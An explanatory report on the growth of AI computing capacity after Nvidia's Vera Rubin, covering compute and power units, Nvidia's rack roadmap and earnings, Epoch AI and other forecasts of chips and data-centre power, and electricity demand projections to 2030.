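# AI computing after Nvidia's Vera Rubin: whether power, cooling and scheduling software can sustain its growth

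## How AI computing capacity is measured and what Nvidia plans after Vera Rubin

AI computing capacity is the amount of calculation that the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence systems can perform. Nearly all of it is in data centres, buildings that hold thousands of chips and the equipment to power and cool them. The American company Nvidia is the largest supplier of these chips, and its newest product line, Vera Rubin, began shipping in the quarter that ended in October 2026. Capacity has grown several-fold a year. Some forecasters expect that growth to continue through 2030, while others expect a shortage of electricity, chips or money to slow it. Some engineers argue that operators could get much more computing from the power they already have. These views are hard to compare because the people who hold them use different units and sometimes measure different things.

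### Operations and number formats

The basic unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a format that allows fractions. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second, which manufacturers write as FLOPS. A petaFLOPS is 10^15 operations a second and an exaFLOPS is 10^18.

How fast a chip runs depends on how many bits it uses for each number. Scientific simulation traditionally uses 64 bits (FP64). AI developers long trained their models in 16-bit formats and have since moved much of the work to 8 bits (FP8) and 4 bits (FP4). Halving the bits lets a chip handle roughly twice as many numbers at once and halves the data it has to move, but makes each number less precise. Four bits can distinguish only sixteen values, so Nvidia's 4-bit format, NVFP4, gives each small block of numbers a shared scaling factor to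 keep them accurate enough to use.

A headline speed therefore means little without its number format. Nvidia's technical description of the Vera Rubin platform lists 50 petaFLOPS of NVFP4 for serving on one Rubin GPU (graphics processing unit), five times the 10 petaFLOPS of its predecessor, Blackwell. In ordinary FP64 arithmetic, the same document lists 33 teraFLOPS for Rubin and 40 for Blackwell, which makes Rubin about a sixth slower.

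Analysts who want to add up chips of different makes and ages usually convert them to H100-equivalents, multiples of the capacity of the H100 chip that Nvidia launched in 2022. The result depends on the number format used. An H100 reaches about 1 petaFLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic and 2 in FP8. A Rubin GPU reaches about 4 and 17, so it counts as four H100s in 16-bit arithmetic and eight or nine in FP8. The H100 has no FP4 circuitry, and if an analyst compares Rubin's best FP4 figure with the H100's FP8 figure, Rubin counts as 25 H100s. Some of the growth in any series from the H100 to Rubin may therefore come from a change of number format, which is a real gain only for work that tolerates the lower precision.

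### Power, energy and overhead

Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in joules (one watt for one second) or watt-hours. An H100 chip is rated at 700 watts, and a server with eight of them can draw about 10 kilowatts. Operators install newer chips by the rack, a cabinet of chips, power supplies and cooling pipes powered as one unit. One rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation already needs more than 100 kilowatts. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

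A site that drew one gigawatt continuously for a year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours. Grid planners tend to work in gigawatts because they have to build for peak demand, while energy agencies often report consumption in terawatt-hours. A forecaster converting between the two must assume how steadily the sites run.

The rated power of a chip or rack is its thermal design power, the level for which engineers size the electricity supply and cooling. Actual draw is usually lower, so an operator who reserves the full design power for every rack leaves some of the site's grid capacity unused. Much of the debate about power-management software is over how much capacity this leaves unused.

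Some of a site's electricity also never reaches the chips. The industry's standard measure of this is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total power of a site divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment (the IT power). A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. At a PUE of 1.2, a one-gigawatt site delivers 833 megawatts to its computers, and the rest goes to cooling, lighting and electrical losses. PUE misses some overhead, however, because it counts conversion losses inside the rack and the power for server fans as IT power.

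This explains why Nvidia can give a higher loss than a good PUE would suggest. The company estimates that roughly 30% of an AI data centre's power is lost to conversion, distribution and cooling before it reaches the GPUs. With a PUE of 1.2, the total would be 30% if about 16% of the power entering the computer were lost before reaching the chip. Nvidia gives no site or measurement for the estimate, which comes from a passage promoting its own liquid-cooled design, so it is more useful as an order of magnitude than as an industry average.

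### Training runs, installed chips and serving

Forecasts of "AI compute" refer to at least three quantities, and a growth rate for one does not apply to the others.

The total computation in a training run, measured in FLOP, is commonly approximated as six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) the model uses on each token (word fragment), multiplied by the number of tokens in the training data. Nvidia's reference case is a model with 10 trillion parameters, trained on 100 trillion tokens within a month. The model is a mixture of experts, which means it uses only some of its parameters on any one token. If it uses one trillion, the run needs 6 × 10^26 FLOP, or about 2.3 × 10^20 every second for thirty days. If the chips achieve 40% of their peak speed, which Nvidia puts at 35 petaFLOPS per Rubin GPU for training, the run needs about 16,500 GPUs, or about 230 racks.

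The computing capacity of the world's stock of AI chips is measured in FLOP per second or H100-equivalents. It rises as new chips are delivered and falls as owners retire old machines. Even if this capacity does not grow, a company can train a much larger model by giving the training run a bigger share of its chips or letting it run longer. The compute used in the largest training run can therefore grow faster than total capacity for some years, but not indefinitely, because a run cannot use more chips than exist and developers do not want to wait several years for a model.

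FLOP are a poor guide to a chip's capacity for serving (also called inference), the computation that goes into answering users. In *Nvidia*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis divide this work into two phases. In the "prefill" phase, the chip processes the user's whole input at once, and its speed is limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. In the "decode" phase, it produces the answer one token at a time, and its speed is limited by how fast it can fetch data from memory. Rubin has five times Blackwell's peak FP4 speed for serving but a little less than three times its memory bandwidth, so there is no reason to expect the chip alone to make a service that spends most of its time decoding five times as fast.

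In March 2026 Nvidia announced an addition to the platform that shows how much the two measures can differ. It is a rack of 256 Groq chips, which hold their data in small amounts of very fast on-chip memory, and it followed a $20 billion deal in which Nvidia licensed the start-up's designs and hired most of its staff. The rack is meant to shorten the wait for each token, for customers who will pay extra for speed. According to Patel and colleagues, each chip manages 1.2 petaFLOPS in FP8. That gives the rack about 300 petaFLOPS, a quarter of what a Vera Rubin rack offers in that format, so it looks like a bad purchase when counted in H100-equivalents.

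Sales figures do not show how much computing capacity is used for training and how much for inference. Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that Nvidia does not report revenue from the two separately, and a buyer can move the same rack from one use to the other.

### Four factors

For all three quantities, what a data centre achieves comes down to one identity:

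**useful computation = site power × share reaching the chips × computation per joule × share of time usefully employed**

Watts are joules per second, so multiplying watts by FLOP per joule gives FLOP per second. The two shares are fractions and don't change the units. For the last factor, a chip that runs for an hour at half its peak speed counts as usefully employed for half an hour. This factor also accounts for chips that are idle or waiting for data, and for work lost to faults. Nvidia uses "goodput" for a closely related idea, the useful work a system completes over time after accounting for restarts, lost progress and slow components.

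If 70% of the power at a one-gigawatt site reaches its H100 chips, those 700 megawatts can run one million of them at 700 watts each. Each chip performs about 2.8 trillion FP8 operations per joule, so the site's peak speed is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, it delivers about 8 × 10^20. This example overstates how many H100s the site can run, because each server also has to power general-purpose processors, network cards and fans. If each GPU is assigned its share of the whole server's maximum draw, nearly 1.3 kilowatts, the site has room for only about 550,000. Many disagreements over "computing per megawatt" come from this choice between counting chip power and counting server power. Either is defensible, provided that the second and third factors use the same one.

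The factors multiply, so their growth rates do too. If computation per joule rose by 40% a year and nothing else changed, tripling useful computation in a year would require more than doubling the power supply. Neither share can exceed one. In the example, perfect delivery of power would multiply output by 1.43 and full use of the chips would multiply it by 2.5, for a combined limit of about 3.6. At a growth rate of several-fold a year, that equals roughly one year's progress, though a year's progress with no extra power is worth billions of dollars to whoever gets it. Only the power supply and computation per joule can keep compounding for a decade.

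Most disputes about the rest of the decade are about how fast each factor can grow. Site power depends on electricity supply and how quickly grids connect new sites. Cooling and power conversion determine the share that reaches the chips. Chip design and number formats determine the computation per joule, while scheduling software and reliability determine how much of the time the chips do useful work. The identity does not include chip manufacturing or investment, although both are needed to fill a site with chips.

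### Vera Rubin NVL72

Nvidia is now shipping the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera CPUs, the general-purpose processors that feed them data. Each Rubin GPU has two large pieces of silicon, or dies, in one package, with 336 billion transistors in total, compared with Blackwell's 208 billion. The GPU also has up to 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor, which it can read at up to 22 terabytes a second. NVLink, Nvidia's short-range network, connects the 72 GPUs at 3.6 terabytes a second each, so software can treat the rack as one large processor.

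Nvidia publishes two FP4 speeds for the GPU. The training speed of 35 petaFLOPS is "dense", meaning that the chip carries out every operation. The inference speed of 50 petaFLOPS depends on a hardware feature that Nvidia describes as adaptive compression. For the rack, the figures are about 2.5 exaFLOPS in training and up to 3.6 in inference. Compared with Blackwell, the chip is 3.5 times as fast in training and five times as fast in inference, with 1.6 times as many transistors. All of these speeds are design peaks that Nvidia published before the racks shipped.

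### Rubin Ultra, Feynman and the trouble with names

Nvidia plans to follow Vera Rubin with Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new generation called Feynman in 2028. Their published specifications are easy to misread because the number after "NVL" has changed meaning twice.

In the Blackwell generation, the number in a rack's name was its number of GPU packages, so an NVL72 had 72 GPUs of two dies each. In March 2025 Nvidia announced that it would count dies instead, and the coming Vera Rubin rack, still with 72 packages, became the NVL144. By January 2026 the company had gone back to counting packages, and the rack was an NVL72 again. An Nvidia post from October 2025 now uses both counts. According to an editor's note, "NVL144" was changed to "NVL72" in the text, but the post still lists 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs for a future rack, a number that makes sense only as a count of dies.

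That 576 comes from a plan Nvidia presented at its developer conference in March 2025. Data Center Dynamics reported that a rack called Rubin Ultra NVL576, due in the second half of 2027, would draw 600 kilowatts and deliver 15 exaFLOPS in FP4 inference and 5 in FP8 training. Each GPU package would hold four dies and a terabyte of memory and reach 100 petaFLOPS. The rack design, Kyber, mounts the computing modules vertically and packs them more tightly than Oberon, the design that Blackwell and Vera Rubin share. At four dies per package, 576 dies would fill 144 packages, which together would deliver 14.4 exaFLOPS, close to the 15 reported.

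By March 2026 the same names referred to different machines. Patel and colleagues use NVL144 for one Kyber rack with 144 Rubin Ultra packages. They use NVL576, which meant a single rack in 2025, for eight Oberon racks of 72 packages each, joined by optical links. They expected Nvidia to build only a small number of these eight-rack systems, for testing.

| Name | Product and date of the name | GPU packages | Dies | Racks | Standing in December 2026 |
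|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | Vera Rubin, March 2025 | 72 | 144 | 1 | Renamed NVL72 |
| NVL72 | Vera Rubin, January 2026 | 72 | 144 | 1 | Shipping |
| NVL576 | Rubin Ultra, March 2025 | 144 | 576 | 1 | Superseded |
| NVL144 | Rubin Ultra, March 2026 | 144 | 576, or 288 with two-die packages | 1 | Reportedly delayed to 2028 |
| NVL576 | Rubin Ultra, March 2026 | 576 | 2,304, or 1,152 with two-die packages | 8 | Small test volumes expected |
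| NVL1152 | Feynman, March 2026 | 1,152 | Not announced | 8 | Planned |

The number of dies in the table is uncertain because Nvidia has reportedly changed Rubin Ultra's design. In March 2026, heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) still described it as a four-die GPU with a terabyte of memory. SemiAnalysis has since reported that Nvidia dropped this version because it was too hard to manufacture and will make one with two dies. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly cancels quad-die Rubin Ultra GPU in favor of dual-GPU design*, which relayed the report as unofficial, the new chip would be about half as powerful as the one originally planned. Wccftech relayed a contrary account, in which Nvidia mounts pairs of two-die chips on one board and loses no performance. Both accounts could be true, since a board with twice as many packages, each half as fast, would perform the same. Whether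 a rack loses performance would then depend on how many of these boards fit in it and how much heat they give off.

If the SemiAnalysis report is right, Rubin Ultra would offer 50 petaFLOPS per package instead of 100, the same as an ordinary Rubin GPU already offers for inference. Any advantage per package would have to come from newer memory and tuning, and a rack of 72 packages would have about the same peak speed as the racks shipping today. The denser Kyber rack was the other route to a faster machine, but in July 2026 Tom's Hardware covered another SemiAnalysis report, which said Kyber would slip to 2028. Nvidia replied only, "Our roadmap is intact." According to The Decoder, Nvidia plans to fill the gap by selling more racks of the existing type. In that case, growth in 2027 would depend more on the number of racks, and so on the power and floor space to install them, than the March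 2025 plan implied.

Little is public about Feynman. Patel and colleagues list the techniques Nvidia has signalled: a manufacturing process called A16, dies stacked and bonded directly together, custom high-bandwidth memory, and co-packaged optics, in which the parts that turn electrical signals into light sit beside the switch chip. The largest configuration on the list joins eight Kyber racks of 144 packages each. They warn that this machine is years away and that its plan will probably change. Given the history of the NVL576, it would be rash to base a capacity forecast on it.

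### Nvidia's results in November 2026

Customer spending is the best current gauge of how fast new capacity is arriving. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier and 20% more than in the previous quarter. Data centre products brought in $107.6 billion of this, 110% more than a year earlier.

Vera Rubin generated about $20 billion in revenue for the quarter, according to Shilov (2026) in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. That is a little under a fifth of Nvidia's data centre revenue, and it matches the forecast Nvidia made before the quarter ended, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. Nvidia calls it the fastest product ramp in its history. The largest cloud companies put the racks into production in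 about a month, half the time the previous generation took, according to Kerravala (2026) in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*.

Blackwood notes that Nvidia gave neither a shipment count nor an average price, so it is harder to establish how much computing capacity $20 billion represents. If a rack cost $4 million, the sum would buy 5,000 racks containing 360,000 GPUs. At $8 million a rack, it would buy half as many. Any estimate of the world's chip stock that starts from Nvidia's revenue depends on a similar assumption about price.

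TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia forecasts revenue of $130 billion, plus or minus 3%, for the quarter to January 2027. The forecast includes no data centre computing revenue from China. It is 12% higher than the previous quarter's revenue, but the period contains an extra week, so revenue per week would rise by only about 4%.

In its longer and bolder forecast, Nvidia expects revenue to grow by roughly 75% in its fiscal year 2028, which runs from early 2027 to January 2028. It had previously forecast 70%. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, repeated the 75% forecast on 1 December, a week after the board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive following his brief resignation. She also said that demand still exceeded supply, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's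 Return* (2026). The same article puts Nvidia's commitments to suppliers at $390 billion. Commitments that large show that Nvidia believes its own forecast, but they are not evidence that its customers will have the electricity to run the machines.

Growth of 75%, measured in dollars, would be slower than the past year's doubling. Computing capacity grows faster than spending when each dollar buys more operations, and more slowly when prices rise. Faster chips and higher prices may both affect growth in 2027. Vera Rubin offers several times Blackwell's speed per chip, but Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from about 75% to between 71% and 72% in the coming quarter, and Shilov reports that rising costs have led the company to revise its pricing for fiscal 2028. Nvidia's revenue also excludes chips from Google, Amazon and AMD, which add to the world's computing capacity.

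## The case that computing capacity keeps growing through 2030

The most detailed case for continued growth comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the computing power, money and energy behind AI, and the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Their researchers argue from a years-long trend and from money that chip buyers have already committed. When something runs short, they expect buyers to pay for more of it or for a substitute, because the computing is worth more to them than the extra cost.

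### Trend, money and price

Training compute for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval is four to six). *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports slower growth in the performance of leading AI supercomputers, at 2.5 times a year, with the number of chips and the performance per chip each growing 1.6 times a year. Developers made up some of the difference by training for longer. If the hardware trend continued, the leading machine of 2030 would have two million chips, cost $200 billion and need 9 GW of power.

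Spending has so far kept pace with the growth in computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, a running collection of findings, puts US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, double its earlier share. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Nvidia's forecast of 75% revenue growth in its fiscal 2028 also suggests that spending will keep rising. However, in June 2026 Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of the largest buyers, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Its case study of Anthropic, published in August, nevertheless found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

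Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, illustrates the argument about price. Epoch AI estimates that it had about 1.1 GW of power capacity in 2026 and represented about $35 billion of capital. At an assumed $100 per megawatt-hour, running it at full capacity for a year would take just under $1 billion of electricity. The capital, spread over five years, comes to $7 billion a year. Doubling the price of power would therefore raise the combined annual cost by about an eighth, and an owner short of computing would probably pay that rather than leave the chips idle. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* includes a December 2025 article in which four of its researchers argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

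This reasoning is sound for anything a buyer can get sooner by paying more. It is weaker when a supplier needs years to build a factory or power line, however much the buyer pays, and it doesn't establish when the spending will solve the problem.

### How the forecasts work

Much of the later work builds on Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* The study estimated the largest training run that each of four possible limits would permit in 2030: electricity, chip manufacturing, training data, and the delay as signals pass between chips. It took the tightest limit as its overall estimate. According to Epoch AI's later summary, training compute could keep growing fourfold a year through 2030, and the largest run would need more than 5 GW. The study left open whether anyone would pay for such a run.

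In August 2025 Epoch and EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, published *Scaling Intelligence*, which forecasts how much power the largest training run will draw. The method is a division:

**growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in energy efficiency × growth in training time)**

More efficient chips do more work per joule, and longer training runs spread the work over more days, so both reduce the power a developer needs at any moment. The researchers expected training compute to keep growing four- to fivefold a year and the efficiency of leading chips to keep improving by about 40% a year. They assumed that training runs, which had been lengthening by 26% to 50% a year, would lengthen by only 10% to 20% a year, because many already lasted more than 100 days and developers in a fast-moving field want results sooner. With middle values, the power needed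 grows by a factor of 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8, each year.

The published range for annual growth in power draw is 2.2 to 2.9 times, and the lower figure is the historical rate. The largest runs in 2025 drew a little over 100 megawatts. Nearly five years of growth at those rates gives the headline forecast that a single run will draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030. The upper part of the range depends on a debatable assumption that developers who cannot make their runs longer will buy more chips to keep compute on trend. Epoch AI acknowledges that they might accept smaller runs instead. The researchers also did not model in detail whether anyone could supply that much electricity.

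*Scaling Intelligence* also forecasts that the total capacity of AI data centres in the US will rise from about 5 GW to more than 50 GW by 2030, and that world capacity will pass 100 GW. It bases this forecast on growth in chip production, on capital spending and on other forecasters' estimates, and assumes that the US will keep half of the world's capacity. A tenfold rise in five years is growth of 58% a year, far slower than the growth it forecasts for the largest run.

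Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned in 2025, extends recent trends in everything that goes into AI to 2030. Epoch looked for reasons why each trend might break and found none compelling. It forecasts that training the largest model of 2030 will take 1,000 times as much compute as training the leading models of 2025, and that the world's installed capacity of leading AI chips will grow 2.3-fold a year. The surprises it takes most seriously are that investors or regulators could turn against the build-out, that chips or energy could run short, and that AI could automate much of its own research, which might speed growth up.

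Epoch AI estimated that a leading training run occupied about 2.5% of installed capacity while it ran. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year and installed capacity only 2.3-fold, that share would nearly double every year. After five years, one run would occupy about 70% of the world's AI chips, or a little over a third if developers lengthened their runs by 15% a year. The thousandfold forecast is the weakest of the headline numbers because it requires either that capacity grow faster or that one company control an extraordinary share of the world's chips.

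*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), written for the AI Futures Project, projects that the world's stock of AI chips will grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 to 18 million at the end of that year, 40 million at the end of 2026 and 100 million at the end of 2027. Dean did not expect a shortage of silicon wafers before 2028, because AI chips took at most 3% of the output of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in 2023. The tighter limits were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory in one unit. Dean expected capacity for both to double each year, but divided this growth by 1.2 because each generation is harder to make. Chip production would therefore grow by a factor of about 1.65 a year. The chips themselves would improve by a factor of 1.35 a year, so total computing capacity would grow by a factor of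 about 2.25 a year.

This forecast slows after 2027, when Dean expected a shortage of wafers to cut annual growth in chip production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold. If chips kept improving 1.35-fold a year, capacity would then grow only 1.7-fold a year and reach some 480 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030. At the 2.3-fold annual rate in *AI in 2030*, it would reach 1.2 billion.

### The chip stock

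Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the best public count of the world's AI chips, is based on sales. It estimates Nvidia's chips from the company's reported revenue and checks the result against Nvidia's disclosed shipment totals. For Google's chips it uses the revenue of Broadcom, a supplier, and for Amazon's it relies mostly on indirect evidence. It converts every chip to H100-equivalents by peak 8-bit speed. Most of the estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. They include delivered chips that may not yet have a data center to run in, and they don't subtract retired chips.

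In June 2026 Epoch AI put sales through the end of 2025 at 20.2 million H100-equivalents. The measurement isn't precise enough to distinguish that from the 18 million Dean forecast in April 2025. The forecast of 40 million for the end of 2026 is probably too low. According to Epoch AI, the stock tripled during 2025, so buyers added about 13.5 million H100-equivalents that year. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, 2026 would add about 34 million, bringing the stock to more than 50 million. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom's shipments of Google chips came to two million in the third quarter alone, a tenth of everything sold through 2025.

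Growth has been less steady than the forecasts suggest. Additions grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT set off the boom. In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022, averaging that surge with the calmer years around it. An older Epoch AI series, which covers only Nvidia's chips, gives 2.3-fold a year since 2019. If the stock at the end of 2025 grows 2.3-, 2.5- or 3.3-fold a year, it will reach 1.3 billion, 2 billion or 7.9 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030. The result depends far more on the year from which growth is measured than on any error in counting chips.

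Growth may have slowed a little further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the change statistically significant. The data also end before Nvidia booked its first Rubin sales, so a lull between chip generations could explain any slowdown. Chips' ability to serve AI models has improved faster than their arithmetic speed suggests. Epoch AI reports that capacity for running AI agents, measured by an index that also accounts for memory and communication between chips, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

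Forecasts of power have been less accurate than forecasts of chips. Dean expected AI data centres to require 15 GW in 2025. Epoch AI puts their capacity in the last quarter of that year at about 30 GW, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Since Dean's chip count was nearly right, most of the gap must come from the power per chip. Dean allowed 1,000 watts for an H100 and its supporting equipment. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's rated power by 2.5 to cover networking, cooling, power distribution and the rest of the site, which makes 1,750 watts for an H100. Average draw at the sites Epoch AI tracks is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, which would mean that AI data centres worldwide draw 18 to 24 GW.

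*Scaling Intelligence* has the same problem. Its US baseline of 5 GW implies only 10 GW worldwide in 2025, since the US has half of the world's capacity. Even if capacity had doubled between the two estimates, it would have reached only 20 GW, a third less than the 30 GW estimate. Starting from 30 GW, capacity needs to grow only 27% a year to pass 100 GW by the end of 2030. The forecast is now likely to come true, mainly because its starting point was too low.

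### The largest sites

Companies seldom publish how much power a data centre can use, so Epoch's researchers estimate it. They find sites through announcements, news reports and databases, and follow construction in satellite images. Nearly all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat, so the cooling equipment on a roof or beside a building indicates how much computing the owner plans to run. Permits and company statements provide more figures. When the researchers know the type and number of chips, they multiply the number by the server power per chip, which is more reliable but seldom possible.

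To get the power of the whole site, the researchers multiply the resulting estimate of IT power by a PUE of about 1.2 for the big cloud companies and 1.4 for others, unless they have better evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), about 80% of the IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Cooling equipment also shows only how much IT power a building can support, and an owner may install it months before the chips arrive.

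In September 2026 Epoch AI reported that the record for the largest site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown 2.3-fold a year. It rose from 237 megawatts of IT power at Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, to 946 at Colossus 2, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. The rate is based on only six records, two of which New Carlisle set by passing its own earlier record. To test the effect of possible errors in size and date, Epoch randomly altered the six records 10,000 times and refitted the trend each time. Most of the results fell between 1.5-fold and 2.9-fold a year. By November New Carlisle had retaken the lead with 1,037 megawatts, as Epoch had projected. Its lead over Colossus 2 is under 10%, well within the margin of error.

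Computing capacity in the record has grown faster than power, by 3.3-fold a year according to Epoch AI. This adds little independent support, because for most sites the researchers calculate computing capacity from the power estimate and the efficiency of the chips each company usually buys. Multiplying 2.3-fold yearly growth in power by 1.4-fold growth in efficiency gives 3.2-fold, so the agreement between the two trends largely reflects how computing capacity was calculated.

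The sites now under construction point to slower growth. Epoch AI identified five that would set power records through 2028. New Carlisle's expansion in late 2026 and a site at Colossus 2 in early 2027 roughly follow the earlier trend, but the three due in 2028 have about half the power the trend predicts. The largest is Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, at 2,263 megawatts. A line fitted to the projected sites rises only 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI calls this weak evidence of a slowdown, because every future date is uncertain and a slower trend within its margin of error would fit all the sites.

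A list of future sites can understate or overstate the capacity to come. Builders have taken some of these data centres from empty land to operation in under two years, so a site that opens in late 2028 may not yet appear in any satellite image. Sites already on the list are more likely to slip than to finish early. In late 2025 Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026, but by June it had lowered the figure to 1.1 million. Stargate, OpenAI's programme of very large data centres, planned more than 9 GW in the US by 2029 and had 0.3 GW in operation in April 2026, according to Epoch AI. Construction has moved quickly since then, though most of the programme is still to be built. By November, Stargate's first site, at Abilene in Texas, had 824 MW of IT power, which Epoch AI ranks third in the world.

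At the slower rate of 1.5-fold a year, the largest site would grow from 946 MW in June 2026 to 4.8 GW by mid-2030, near the bottom of the 4 to 16 GW range forecast for a single training run in 2030. At 2.3-fold a year, it would reach 26 GW, well above the top of the range. This comparison is only a rough check, because a run may use part of a site or span several. It suggests that a run could reach the lower end of the range even if the recent trend does not continue.

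### The track record

Most of the forecasts that can already be compared with an estimate are Dean's, because *Compute Forecast* gives figures for every year.

| Quantity | Forecast | Date of forecast | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World chip stock, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | April 2025 | 20.2 million |
| World chip stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | April 2025 | Over 50 million if the pace holds |
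| World AI power capacity, 2025 | 15 GW | April 2025 | About 30 GW, with a larger allowance per chip |
| Yearly growth of installed capacity | 2.3-fold | 2025 | About 2.5-fold for new additions |
| Compute spending of the leading AI company, 2026 | $40 billion | April 2025 | Anthropic close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter |
| Colossus 2 in 2026 | 1.4 million H100-equivalents | Late 2025 | 1.1 million |
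| Largest training run, early 2026 | 4 × 10^27 FLOP | April 2025 | Largest known run is 5 × 10^26 |

The forecasts of chips and spending have done well, and the chip forecasts that missed were mostly too low. But both sets of forecasts have been tested for two years at most, a short period in which money was plentiful and the industry was still using up spare factory capacity.

The last row is hard to score because developers rarely disclose training compute. The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is the one for Grok 4, a model that Musk's AI company released in July 2025. It used an eighth of the compute Dean forecast for early 2026, but a larger run may well have taken place. In spring 2026, New Carlisle had the equivalent of about 700,000 H100s, enough to perform 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP in a hundred days at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. That is about what the fivefold trend predicts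 a year after Grok 4, so a run of this size was possible, but this doesn't show that one took place. Epoch's forecasts of both power and model size depend on the growth of training compute, the trend that is hardest for outsiders to check.

### Shared inputs and what extrapolation can show

Several forecasts agree on growth of a little over twofold a year, but they rely heavily on one source, Epoch, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. Epoch wrote or co-wrote three of the four. Dean took the 1.35-fold improvement in chips from Epoch's historical trend and checked estimates of the big companies' chip holdings against Epoch's 2024 study. *AI in 2030* and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* both include the same $200 billion cluster. Almost every estimate in the table above is also Epoch's, so if the institute overcounts chips, the same error will affect both the forecasts and the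 results they are compared with.

Dean's estimate of chip production is an outside check that supports Epoch's extrapolation until 2027, when the two diverge. It is based on the expansion plans of packaging and memory suppliers, and before 2027 it shows nearly the same growth. Nvidia's reported revenue is another outside check. It doubled in the past year, which is consistent with rapid growth in the stock of installed chips.

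Extrapolation also cannot show that suppliers will deliver what a trend requires, but it can estimate the requirement, and the corrected baseline changes that estimate considerably. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* puts growth in AI's total energy demand at about 1.6-fold a year, which is roughly what remains of 2.3-fold growth in capacity after a 40% gain in efficiency. From 30 GW at the end of 2025, that rate leads to almost 200 GW at the end of 2029 and about 315 GW a year later. If the US kept half, it would need nearly 160 GW for AI in 2030, about an eighth of the 1,280 GW of generating capacity that Dean gives for the country in 2025. World capacity could pass the 100 GW in *Scaling Intelligence* while growing at half the recent pace or less, but it would have to reach about three times that level to stay on the trend in *AI in 2030*.

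## The case that growth slows for want of power, chips or money

If AI's energy demand keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, as in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, AI data centres will need about ten times as much power at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2025. Many sceptics of this growth expect electricity to run short first, because Nvidia brings out a faster chip every year while a power plant or transmission line takes several years to build. Others think factories cannot make enough chips and memory, or that investors will stop multiplying their spending before the end of the decade. If power is scarce, data-centre owners should replace old chips with more efficient ones, but if chips are scarce, they should keep the old ones running.

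### Electricity demand in 2030

The research firm Gartner (2026) expects the world's data centres, including those that do no AI work, to use 565 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2026, 26% more than the 447 TWh of 2025. It forecasts 702 TWh for 2027 and more than 1,200 TWh for 2030. Most of the growth to 2027 comes from servers built for AI, which Gartner expects to use 175 TWh in 2026 and 258 TWh in 2027, up from 95 TWh in 2025. It expects the consumption of conventional servers to grow by only 1% or 2% a year, and AI servers to overtake them in 2027. Cooling and other infrastructure use the rest.

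Gartner also gives its forecast as power: 104 GW in 2025, 132 GW in 2026 and 290 GW in 2030. These figures are about twice the average draw, since 447 TWh a year is an average of 51 GW, so they probably describe peak demand or the capacity operators reserve.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, gives a higher starting figure and a lower final one. Its 2026 update, *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, puts data centres' electricity consumption at 485 TWh in 2025 and projects 950 TWh in 2030, about 3% of the world's electricity demand. The data company S&P Global (2026) expects US data centre capacity to more than double between 2026 and 2030.

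In November 2025, Gartner (2025) forecast 980 TWh for 2030, from almost the same starting point. Seven months later, it raised that forecast by more than a fifth.

| Forecast | Coverage | 2025 | 2030 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner, November 2025 | World, energy | 448 TWh | 980 TWh | 17% |
| Gartner, June 2026 | World, energy | 447 TWh | Over 1,200 TWh | 22% or more |
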